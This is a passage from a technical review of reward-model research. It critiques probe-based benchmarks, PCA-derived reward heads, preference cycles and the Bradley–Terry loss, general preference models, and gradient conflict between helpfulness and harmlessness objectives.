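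If constant guessing scores 54.5, 71.7, 74.5, 72.6, 90.9 and 82.2% on the benchmark's six dimensions, it averages 74.4%, and the models' averages should be compared with that figure. GPM-Gemma-2B beats guessing by only 0.2 points on average. It is 19.5 points better on harmlessness and no better on any other dimension. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B is 36.4 points better on harmlessness and at most 0.2 points better on the rest. Even URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has the highest average at 80.6%, exactly matches the guessing score on coherence, complexity and verbosity. The similar verbosity scores of small and large models therefore don't show that a small encoder represents verbosity as well as a large one.

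A classifier can score below the guessing level even when the information is present. Suppose that 72% of test responses are helpful. A classifier that correctly labels 65% of the helpful responses and 65% of the unhelpful ones has learned something, but its overall accuracy is 65%, lower than the 72% from calling every response helpful. Averaging the accuracy on each label would give the classifier 65% and the constant guess 50%. Huo and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

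The hard set has a different problem. RM-Gemma-2B averages 44.4% on it, against 57.8% for the Gemma-2-2B baseline, as if preference training had made a small encoder worse. More than half of the difference comes from coherence, where RM-Gemma-2B scores 21.5% and the baseline 63.8%, and where random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. Ten of the 35 models score low on the same three attributes, with 27–33% on correctness, 17–22% on coherence and 38–41% on complexity. Two of the ten have 27 billion parameters. No model scores between 22% and 60% on coherence.

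A gap that wide suggests a fault in ten of the runs, such as labels that meant different things in training and testing. A poor representation would not explain the gap, because a classifier can learn to predict the most common label even without useful information. RM-Gemma-2B's results on three of the six dimensions are probably artefacts, and its low average is not evidence that preference training harms small encoders.

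### What controls would add

A standard safeguard in probing research is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same vectors, but with arbitrary labels. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word gets a random label and keeps it, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control, much of its success may come from its ability to memorise. The same 90% would be better evidence about the representation if the control score were 55%.

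For MRMBench, the arbitrary labels would have to depend on something that recurs in the test set, such as the first word of the response. Huo and colleagues report no such control. It would matter when comparing models of different sizes, because a probe on a wider vector has more weights to fit. With two labels, a probe has 8,192 weights on a vector of length 4,096 and 4,096 weights on a vector of length 2,048. A simpler baseline, a classifier given only the number of tokens in a response, would show how much of the verbosity score can be achieved without a language model.

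Probes can also miss information that a model represents. The 7-billion-parameter model from *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* already has a verbosity output computed from the same kind of vector, yet its probe scores only 73.0% on verbosity, well below the guessing level. With so few updates and such low learning rates, some of these classifiers may not have finished learning. Fitting each one until its loss stopped falling would test this with little compute.

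Even a well-controlled probe wouldn't show that the reward depends on the information the probe detects, because the probe learns its own weights and ignores those of the reward head. ArmoRM uses the frozen encoder of another reward model, FsfairX, and the two have identical probe scores on all six dimensions of the hard set, although they score responses differently. To test whether the reward depends on that information, researchers need to intervene, such as by making a response more harmful while changing nothing else or by switching off individual neurons, and then check whether the score changes.

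Huo and colleagues offer indirect evidence that probe accuracy matters. They trained ten reward models, half from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and half from LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and used each to train the same language model with RLHF. On every dimension, the reward model's hard-set accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting language model beat its starting point. For overall quality the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench.

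But the ten reward models differ only in base model and amount of data. More data probably improves both the reward and the representation of every dimension, so the correlation for verbosity could be high even if none of the ten rewards depended on verbosity. Reward models with equal overall accuracy but different strengths would make a better test.

### Inference-time probing

Huo and colleagues also tried to identify which dimensions a reward model relies on for a particular response. Their method, inference-time probing, groups responses with known labels and averages the vectors in each group to get centroids for each dimension. It then measures the distance from a new response's vector to each centroid. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. For example, a request for pipe bomb instructions paired with a refusal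 lies close to these centroids.

This interpretation doesn't follow, because the distance doesn't depend on the reward head. A vector can move far from a centroid at right angles to the head without changing its score. The pipe-bomb example may lie close to the harmlessness centroids only because PKU-SafeRLHF contains many dangerous requests.

The method did better as a filter. While training a language model with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Huo and colleagues discarded every response whose vector was more than 140 units from all the centroids. The resulting model beat its starting point in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.4% without the filter and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. In a follow-up test, one centroid per dimension worked almost as well as two (63.0% against 63.5%). A single centroid averages helpful and unhelpful responses together,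 so it can hardly represent a preference. The filter probably detects responses unlike the labelled ones, on which the reward is less reliable.

### Why no model leads on every dimension

No reward model ranks near the top on all six dimensions. Huo and colleagues suggest that the preference data may neglect some dimensions, or that current training methods may balance them poorly. Noise can explain much of the pattern without either cause. On complexity, the best easy-set score is 91.2% and guessing appears to score 90.9%, a difference of about three responses out of 1,038. Rankings on such a dimension are mostly noise, so one model would be unlikely to come first on all six even if training balanced them perfectly.

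Skewed data could plausibly explain why harmlessness scores vary so much between models, but they don't easily explain the result for the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. Its name indicates that it was trained on HH-RLHF, which has tens of thousands of harmlessness comparisons, but its harmlessness score is at chance. Either those comparisons left little information about harmlessness that a linear classifier could detect, or the probe failed.

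There is no direct evidence of poor balancing here. GPM-Gemma-2B scores higher than the Gemma-2-2B baseline on all six dimensions, and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B likewise beats the model most similar to it. If training had improved one dimension at the expense of another, at least one score might have fallen, though the guessing problem makes most of these gains hard to interpret. Testing both explanations would require training copies of one encoder on different mixtures of data, and on each dimension alone. Huo and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the mixture.

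### Principal components as reward heads

MRMBench needs labels for every dimension it tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for preference dimensions in ordinary comparisons instead. Their Decomposed Reward Models start from a frozen encoder. For each comparison they subtract the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's:

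$$\mathbf{z}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chosen}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{rejected}}$$

Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, followed by the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes the weight vector of a linear head. Vectors of length *d* give *d* heads, which means 2,048 for the 2-billion-parameter encoder and 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The analysis doesn't determine which way along a direction people prefer, so each head also has a counterpart with its weights negated.

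Large variation does not necessarily mean strong preference. Suppose the first coordinate of **z** is the difference in length and the second is the difference in correctness, and half the data points are (5, 1) and half are (−5, 1). The chosen response is always more correct but is longer only half the time. PCA subtracts the average, (0, 1), which leaves (5, 0) and (−5, 0). The first principal component is therefore length, which ranks only half the pairs correctly. Correctness ranks every pair correctly, but it comes last because it has no variation left.

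Luo and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry training nevertheless leads to roughly the same directions. They assume that the average difference is zero, approximate the gradient for small score differences and set it to zero, which gives

$$\Sigma\mathbf{w} = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\,\mathbf{w}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ > 0 is the strength of a penalty on large weights and *c* is a constant. Any non-zero solution would be a principal component. But *c* comes from the approximation 1 − σ(*x*) ≈ 1/2 − *x*/4, so it equals −1/4, and the equation would require a negative variance. The only solution is **w** = 0. That is what one should expect, because if the average difference is zero, no direction favours the chosen responses on average. Luo and colleagues do call the connection approximate, but the problem is larger than that, and the case for the components has to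 rest on the experiments.

The experiments are more encouraging, because the direction of greatest variation in real data evidently does track preference. Luo and colleagues extracted components from 550,000 comparisons, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. With the 2-billion-parameter encoder, the first component, which is the direction of greatest variation, scored 73.5% on RewardBench by itself, and a head trained on the same comparisons scored 73.3%.

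To adapt the heads to new preferences, Luo and colleagues used 50 components and their opposites, making 100 heads. They measured each head's Bradley–Terry loss on a few example comparisons and gave heads with a lower loss more weight in a weighted sum. A component and its opposite largely cancel if the examples favour neither, so the components that consistently separate the examples have the most influence. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench with 15 examples per category, and on five categories of RPR, a test of context-dependent preferences, with five examples per category. The "random heads" were adapted in the same way but used random directions. Where Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of random heads, the table gives the better result.

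| Encoder | Test | One trained head | Random heads, adapted | Components, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Random heads provide 13.4 of the 18.6 points that the small encoder gains on RPR. Most of the gain therefore comes from seeing five examples of what the user wants, which the single trained head never saw. The components add a further gain in every row. For gemma-2-9b-it, a general instruction-tuned model, Luo and colleagues claim gains of 7.8% and 26% over the single head, but those figures match the gains over the random heads. The gains over the single head are about 9% on RewardBench and 7% on RPR.

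Adaptation helps the small encoder most, narrowing its gap to the 8-billion-parameter encoder on RPR from 13.0 points to 3.1. As with ArmoRM, the frozen encoder's vector already held information, in this case about humour and user-friendliness, that a single head used poorly. Adaptation helps less on RewardBench's safety category, where it raises the small encoder only from 75.9% to 78.3% while the larger one stays near 89%. MRMBench's largest gap between model sizes is also on harmlessness, so small encoders may lack safety information that a linear head could use. Both comparisons, though, are between a Gemma model and a Llama model, so size may not be the only cause of the gaps.

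### Whether the components deserve their names

Luo and colleagues describe their components as capturing preferences such as safety and humour. They chose the names by testing the first 100 components on every category and noting which did best on each. For the small encoder, component 9 came first on humour with 96.4%, but also tied for first on user-friendliness with 79.8%. Component 12 came first on both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

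Some of these results are stronger than luck would produce. Each category has just over 80 comparisons, and the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64%. The head that scored 96.4% clearly responds to some feature that distinguishes the funny responses in that test. That feature might be informality, exclamation marks or short sentences, any of which could also make a response seem user-friendly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what each head represents.

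The mathematics also gives reason to doubt that the components match named preferences. By construction, scores from different components are uncorrelated across the comparisons used to find them. People's judgements of different qualities often correlate, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer, so two such qualities can't each have their own component. And where two components have nearly equal variance, a slightly different sample of comparisons could rotate both into new directions. The components are useful directions for building a reward for a particular user, but component 9's success on a test labelled "humour" doesn't show that it represents a preference for humour.

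## Why one score can fail however rich the vector is

Even if an encoder made every preference dimension linearly readable in **h**, a reward model with a single score could still fail to match people's choices. A score puts all the responses to a prompt in one order, but the pooled preferences of several people don't always form a consistent order.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a standard example from voting theory. A third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. The three groups might care most about helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, respectively. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No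 score can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu and colleagues also prove that if there are no ties or cycles, some score reproduces every majority preference.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a richer vector can make the problem worse because it distinguishes more responses and so exposes more cycles. They call preferences rationalizable if some score reproduces them. Their account of where the loss comes from is exact and useful, but their further claim that a vector of intermediate size is often best doesn't follow from it.

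### Where the loss comes from

Annotators may each follow the Bradley–Terry model but have different hidden scores. The pooled probability p̄ that response *y* beats response *y′* is the average of the annotators' probabilities. This average need not fit the Bradley–Terry model, so p̄ may not correspond to any single set of scores.

Two responses with the same vector must get the same score. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, but even a model that predicted every p̄ exactly would have some Bradley–Terry loss, because people disagree. The excess loss is the reward model's loss minus that amount.

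Dong and colleagues then define p̃, the average of p̄ over all pairs of responses that have the same two vectors. It is the best prediction that anyone could make from the vectors. The excess loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^{*}=\mathbb{E}\,D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)+\mathbb{E}\,D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r_y-r_{y'}))$$

Here *D*(*p*‖*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting *q* when the true probability is *p*. The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from distinctions that the vector discards. The second is the agreement cost, the loss from forcing what remains into a single score. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for every pair with the same two vectors, so only the average of p̄ within such a group affects the second term.

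Disagreement over two responses adds nothing to either term. If half the annotators prefer a frank answer and half prefer a refusal, equal scores correctly predict the 50% split, although many users will dislike whichever response the system picks. The agreement term can be nonzero only with three or more responses.

### The three-response cycle

In the cycle above, each response beats the next with probability 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1, so the score difference would have to be log 2, or about 0.69, for each pair. Going round the loop, the three differences would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores,

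$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

The best available score is the same for all three items in the cycle. If a set of unequal scores were best, shifting it round the cycle by one place and by two would give two more sets that were equally good. The average of the three sets gives every item the same score, and because the loss is convex, its loss is no higher than theirs.

A constant score predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for losses in natural logarithms), while a model that predicted 2/3 would have a loss of 0.637. The constant score's loss is therefore about 0.057 nats higher for each pair of distinct responses, roughly 9% above the loss that disagreement makes unavoidable.

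Dong and colleagues compare a vector that separates all three responses with a coarser one that gives A and C the same vector. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so p̃ is 1/2 under the coarser vector, and the constant score matches it exactly. The table shows the excess loss in nats per distinct pair.

| Vector | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
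| Separates A, B and C | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Gives A and C the same vector | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |

The finer vector exposes the cycle, but the total stays the same. All that changes is the column in which the loss appears.

A reward model's accuracy can look better than its loss in such a case. Scores that put A slightly above B and B slightly above C agree with 56% of individual judgements, compared with 50% for random guessing and 67% for always predicting the majority preference. If the gaps are tiny, the loss is barely above its minimum. The ranking is still arbitrary, because the order B, C, A would do equally well.

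Scores can also give the wrong probabilities when there is no Condorcet cycle. According to *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C. The order is clearly A, B, C, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two figures would imply that about 84% prefer A to C. The best-fitting scores predict 64%, 64% and 76%, with an average excess loss of about 0.008 nats. This error matters to a developer who relies on calibrated probabilities, but not to one who only wants the responses in the right order.

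### Whether an intermediate dimension is best

Dong and colleagues call a series of embeddings nested if the dimension increases and each embedding keeps every distinction made by the one before. In the simplest case, the model sees the first ten coordinates of a fixed list, then the first eleven, and so on. The embedding loss can't rise as the dimension of nested embeddings grows.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. The excess loss is at least twice the mean squared gap between p̄ and p̃, plus an amount proportional to how often three randomly chosen responses form a clear cycle, as seen through the vector. Triples that include a very lopsided pair count for less. A constant vector shows no cycles. A clear cycle in the true preferences remains visible unless the vector blurs it, so the guaranteed number of visible cycles rises as the blurring decreases. Because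 one term falls while the guaranteed minimum of the other rises, they infer that both the smallest and the largest vectors can be suboptimal.

A head on the larger vector can always reproduce the score from the smaller one. For example, a linear head on eleven coordinates can give the eleventh a weight of zero and keep the other ten weights, which leaves every response's score and the model's loss unchanged. So with nested embeddings and the best possible head, the total excess loss can't rise with dimension. The agreement cost can go up, but never by more than the embedding loss goes down. This holds even if a lower bound on the loss falls and then rises with dimension, because the loss may lie well above the bound and have a different shape.

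The theorem also covers only scores whose predicted probability for each pair of responses is no further from 50% than p̃ is. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but it excludes the best scores in the 70% example, which predict 76% for a pair where the limit is 70%. The limit also changes as the vector gets finer, so the theorem may permit a score for a coarse vector but exclude it for a fine one. Among the permitted scores, the best loss could rise with dimension, but developers don't impose any such limit in training.

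### What the experiments measured

Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that the total is often lowest at an intermediate dimension. In their synthetic data, several types of annotator compare items from a finite set. The annotators' utilities combine a shared ranking, a cyclic part that differs between types, and noise. The researchers also use three real data sets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). MiniLM and MPNet, which are pretrained sentence encoders and not reward models, turn the texts into vectors.

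The appendix on fitting suggests a different explanation for the minima. At each dimension, Dong and colleagues group the items that share an embedding and fit one score per group by gradient descent, with a decaying learning rate that starts at 0.05. One free score per group is an unrestricted head, so if the embeddings are nested and the fits reach their optimum, the total can't rise as the dimension increases. The synthetic embeddings are nested by construction, so a rise there must have another cause, such as sampling error or fits that stopped short of the optimum.

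Stopping training too early could produce the reported shape. Suppose all scores start out equal and the loss is an average over pairs. As the number of groups grows, each group appears in a smaller share of the pairs. If a score is wrong by the same amount against every other group, its gradient is about 25 times smaller with 100 equal-sized groups than with two. At dimension zero there is one group and the score is constant. With a few groups, gradient descent finds good scores and the total falls. With hundreds, the scores hardly move in the same number of steps, and the total climbs back towards that of a constant score. The appendix gives neither the number of steps nor the starting scores, so this explanation is likely but not established. Running each fit until its loss stopped falling would settle the question.

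Dong and colleagues also test direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is based on how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. For this test they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. Since they fitted nothing at any dimension, a minimum in these curves reflects how well that model's rewards suit each grouping.

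In the synthetic data, their "dimension" is the length of a binary code, not the width of an encoder. Ten dimensions can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 groups of responses, while a single real-valued coordinate can distinguish any number. Even a real optimum at, say, eight bits would not be a reason to prefer an encoder with 576 coordinates to one with 2,048.

Finally, Dong and colleagues claim that training the vector and the score together does not tend to find the best balance. The process they analyse also shifts the pool of responses towards high-scoring ones after each round, as repeated rounds of RLHF would. In their simulation the total excess loss rose over ten rounds, but they measured it on a different mix of responses each round. The result doesn't apply to ordinary reward-model training, because that keeps its comparisons fixed.

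A smaller vector may still be preferable when data is limited. A finer vector leaves fewer comparisons for each distinction, so the head may fit noise. Testing for this would require held-out comparisons, but these experiments measured the loss on the data used for fitting.

### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one preference cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that annotators rank responses at random, with better responses tending to come earlier, and that no response is overwhelmingly better than another. If cycles are rare among real responses, a single score still loses little agreement with the annotators' preferences.

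One cycle among hundreds of responses barely raises the loss, though, because the loss depends on the share of triples that form cycles. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them. Real mixtures are not random, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish, so the true share could be much lower. It could also be higher on divisive prompts.

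Measurements on real data are indirect. In Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from different language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beats every other selected model in the Arena data, although the votes violate stricter assumptions about a total order. These results are averaged over many prompts, which could hide cycles on individual prompts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examines individual questions, but with language models as judges. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. Some of these cycles may be simple inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles may also arise when a model's choices pool several orderings that are each coherent.

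HH-RLHF can't supply the missing figure because it has only two replies to compare at each turn, and a cycle needs at least three. A suitable data set would have many people compare at least three responses to each prompt. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) provides a method for splitting such comparisons into a part that a global ranking explains and a cyclic remainder, which it further divides into local and global cycles. If the remainder is mostly local, the ranking is unreliable for closely ranked items but reliable for distant ones. Best-of-n sampling would then sometimes pick the wrong response from several of nearly equal quality, which is a mild failure.

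### One score per dimension

If a cycle arises because people weigh different criteria, separate scores can remove it. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for helpfulness, B, C, A for harmlessness, and C, A, B for brevity. A model with three heads can reproduce all three orders if the data has separate labels for each dimension. Separate scores don't help when people disagree about a single dimension, such as which of the three answers is most helpful.

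The conflict returns as soon as the system has to pick one response. If it compares responses by a majority of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found the same effect in benchmark results for language models. Comparing models by majority over triples of measures such as accuracy, running time and output length produced at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

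A weighted sum combines the scores into one, which avoids cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that ArmoRM also combines its scores into one. If each response in the example gets 2 points for coming first on a criterion, 1 for second and 0 for last, all three total 3 with equal weights. Any small change in the weights breaks the tie, so the weights decide the winner. Letting each user set the weights avoids pooling people who disagree, but requires finding out what each user wants.

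Thresholds are an alternative to weights. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) trains language models to maximise one objective while keeping the others above set levels. In the example, a rule might pick the most helpful response that gets at least 1 point for harmlessness, which excludes A and leaves B. If the rule requires at least 1 point for brevity instead, it excludes B and leaves A. Thresholds are easier to explain than weights, but the choice of threshold determines the outcome just as the choice of weights does.

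### Scoring pairs instead of responses

General preference models keep the cycle instead of removing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each response's score with a short vector. In the simplest version it has two coordinates, (*a*, *b*), and the log-odds that response *i* beats response *j* are

$$s_{ij}=a_i b_j-b_i a_j$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign. If *b* is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to *a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, a response beats those that lie up to half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three vectors of length 0.89, placed 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so they reproduce the two-thirds cycle with no excess loss. With more coordinates, the log-odds are a sum of several such terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2*k* coordinates can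 represent any pattern of preferences among *k* responses.

The head that produces these vectors uses the same pooled representation as an ordinary reward head. The encoder still runs once per response, and comparing two responses then takes only a few multiplications. A model that takes both responses in one input can also represent cyclic preferences, but it needs one pass per pair, so sixteen candidates require 120 passes instead of 16.

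Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with a small encoder, Gemma-2B-it. They built comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings so that the preferences ran in a loop, for example from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness and back. The general preference model got every comparison right on four such sets. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a loop right, or about 67%. The Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%, which was fairly close to that limit on three of the sets, though Zhang and colleagues liken its results to random guessing. The test pairs differed from the training pairs, so the result shows that a small encoder can support cyclic preferences. It doesn't show that real preferences are cyclic, because the researchers constructed the cycles.

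Results on standard benchmarks are mixed. The table shows average accuracy in percent, using the best-performing vector length for the general preference model. Zhang and colleagues ran the RewardBench tests, and Huang and colleagues ran those on its successor, RewardBench 2.

| Encoder | Test | Bradley–Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | RewardBench | 74.85 | 82.29 |
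| Gemma-2B-it | RewardBench 2 | 55.93 | 56.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RewardBench | 90.56 | 91.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RewardBench 2 | 70.10 | 70.08 |

Cycles are unlikely to explain the small encoder's large gain of 7.4 points, because each RewardBench item has one correct and one incorrect response, and a single score could in principle rank every such pair correctly. The general preference model also fixes the length of its vectors and adds a gate that depends on the prompt, and either change might make training easier. On RewardBench 2, with the same base models and similar training data, the advantage almost disappears.

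Huang and colleagues show that the general preference model can't use two coordinates to represent one response beating all the others while those others form a cycle. The vectors in a cycle surround the origin, so no vector has all of them within half a turn on the same side. With any fixed number of coordinates, there are some cycles for which the model can't also represent an overall winner. Their model adds an ordinary score to the pairwise term, so the winner can have a high score. It reaches 57.63% on RewardBench 2 with the 2-billion-parameter encoder and 70.95% with the 8-billion-parameter one. These are gains of about a point, and variants of the model differ by nearly as much. For example, with longer vectors on the larger encoder, removing the constraint on vector length improved accuracy by 0.58 points.

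### Choosing from a cycle

Representing a cycle perfectly doesn't determine which response to use. If one response beats every other, the choice is easy even when the rest form a cycle, and a single score can also rank that response first. In the example, no response beats every other, so two thirds of annotators would have preferred a different answer whichever one the system gives.

One proposal is to choose the response at random. In Nash learning from human feedback, two language models compete to produce the response that people prefer. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single response only if that response beats all others. In the three-way cycle, the solution gives each response a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any fixed alternative. This spreads dissatisfaction evenly, which may suit questions of opinion but is harder to defend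 when one of the three responses appeals mainly to people who care little about harm.

Zhang and colleagues instead average each response's log-odds against a sample of other responses and train the language model to favour those with a high average. This again gives each response a single score, which depends on the sample. If the sample contains one copy each of A, B and C, all three average zero. If it contains C twice, B averages 0.17, C zero and A −0.17. B then scores highest because C, the response it beats, appears more often.

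Training with the general preference model also made outputs longer. After three rounds of training with a reward from the 2-billion-parameter encoder, Llama-3-8B's responses averaged 2,582 tokens with the general preference model and 2,151 with Bradley–Terry. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of response quality, the responses trained with the general preference model beat GPT-4-turbo's 48.3% of the time, compared with 44.2% for Bradley–Terry. After the test corrected for length, their win rate was 37.7%, lower than Bradley–Terry's 42.2%.

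## What gradient conflict is and how to measure it

Gradient conflict arises during training when the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients oppose each other. A small step along their sum then improves each objective less than a step along that objective's gradient alone, and can even make one of them worse. This problem is separate from cycles in people's preferences, which a single score can't represent even if training works perfectly.

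Researchers usually measure this with the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If **g**₁ and **g**₂ are the gradients of two losses on the weights they share, then

$$\cos\phi=\frac{\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_2\|}$$

where ‖**g**‖ is a gradient's length, or norm. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposite. They conflict if it is negative. The conflict rate is the share of measurements with a negative cosine, for example over one pass through the data. It ignores the strength of a conflict, so a cosine of −0.01 counts as much as one of −0.9.

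### When a joint step still lowers both losses

Suppose two losses share two weights and have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The inner product is −0.5 and the cosine is −0.45, so the gradients conflict. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of their sum, (0.5, 1), from the weights. For a small step, each loss falls by the step size times the inner product of its own gradient with that sum. With a step size of 0.01, both losses still fall, the first by 0.005 and the second by 0.0075. A step on the first loss alone would have lowered it by 0.01, so the conflict halves the progress on that loss.

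If the second gradient is instead (−2, 1), the cosine is −0.89 and the sum is (−1, 1). The same step now raises the first loss by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.03.

In general, a small joint step lowers both losses if and only if

$$\cos\phi>-\min\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{g}_1\|}{\|\mathbf{g}_2\|},\ \frac{\|\mathbf{g}_2\|}{\|\mathbf{g}_1\|}\right)$$

If the gradients are equally long, the right-hand side is −1, so both losses fall unless the gradients are exactly opposite. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, any cosine below −0.1 raises the loss with the shorter gradient. The cosine alone therefore doesn't show whether a step raises one of the losses.

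Weighting the losses can make both of them fall. In the second example, this happens when the second loss is multiplied by anything between 0.4 and 0.5. Such weights exist for any two gradients that aren't exactly opposite, but their range changes during training, so a weight fixed in advance can fall outside it. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for adjusting the gradients instead of relying on weighted losses.

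The condition holds only for small steps. Suppose both losses are θ², with θ at 1 and a step size of 0.6. A step on one loss moves θ to −0.2, and the loss drops from 1 to 0.04. A step on both moves θ to −1.4, and each loss rises to 1.96, even though the cosine between their gradients was 1. The condition also requires the update to follow the raw sum of the gradients. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate, so with them a researcher should take the inner product of each loss's gradient with the actual update.

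### Opposite labels on the same pair

Take two responses *a* and *b* to one prompt, and let **z** be the difference between their pooled representations, **h**ₐ − **h**ᵦ. The head for preference dimension *k* gives a score difference of **w**ₖᵀ**z**. Let *s*ₖ be +1 if *a* is better on that dimension and −1 if *b* is. The Bradley–Terry loss is then −log σ(*s*ₖ**w**ₖᵀ**z**), and its gradient on the encoder's weights is

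$$\mathbf{g}_k=-s_k\,c_k\,J^\top\mathbf{w}_k$$

Here *J* is the Jacobian of **z**, a matrix that lists how fast each coordinate of **z** changes with each encoder weight. The factor *c*ₖ is the probability the model gives to the wrong response, which is always positive.

Suppose helpfulness favours *a*, harmlessness favours *b*, and both dimensions use the same head **w**. One gradient is −*c*₁*J*ᵀ**w** and the other is +*c*₂*J*ᵀ**w**. They point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, unless *J*ᵀ**w** is zero. The derivation doesn't involve the number of parameters, so this holds for an encoder of any size.

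With a score difference of 1, as in the earlier example, the two gradients are 0.27 and 0.73 times as long as *J*ᵀ**w**. Their sum pushes the scores together until they are equal and the gradients cancel. The cosine of −1 in this case comes from disagreement in the labels, so a larger encoder or a better optimiser would not change it.

With separate heads, the inner product of the gradients is

$$\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_2=s_1s_2\,c_1c_2\;\mathbf{w}_1^\top JJ^\top\mathbf{w}_2$$

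Because *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive, the sign depends only on the labels and on **w**₁ᵀ*JJ*ᵀ**w**₂. *JJ*ᵀ is a *d* × *d* matrix whose off-diagonal entries measure how much the encoder weights that move one coordinate of **z** also move another. If the labels are opposite, the gradients conflict only when **w**₁ᵀ*JJ*ᵀ**w**₂ is positive.

For example, let the heads be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let

$$JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

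Then **w**₁ᵀ*JJ*ᵀ**w**₂ is 1, and opposite labels give a cosine of −0.5 between the gradients. The heads are at right angles, but the gradients conflict because the two coordinates depend partly on the same encoder weights. If training changes the encoder so that different weights control each coordinate, the off-diagonal entries of *JJ*ᵀ become zero and the conflict disappears. Changing the second head to (−0.5, 1) also removes the conflict, without changing the encoder.

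If **w**₁ᵀ*JJ*ᵀ**w**₂ were negative, the gradients would align when the labels disagree but conflict when the labels agree. For a given *J*, only a value of zero avoids conflict in both cases.

### Conflict between different inputs

HH-RLHF has no pairs labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so any conflict between its two subsets comes from different inputs. For example, annotators might prefer a recipe over a refusal in one comparison and a refusal over bomb-making instructions in another.

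Suppose the encoder has one coordinate for compliance, +1 if the response complies and −1 if it refuses, and the head gives it a weight *a*. In both comparisons, the complying response outscores the refusal by 2*a*. Training on the recipe comparison raises *a* and training on the bomb comparison lowers it, so their gradients with respect to *a* have a cosine of −1.

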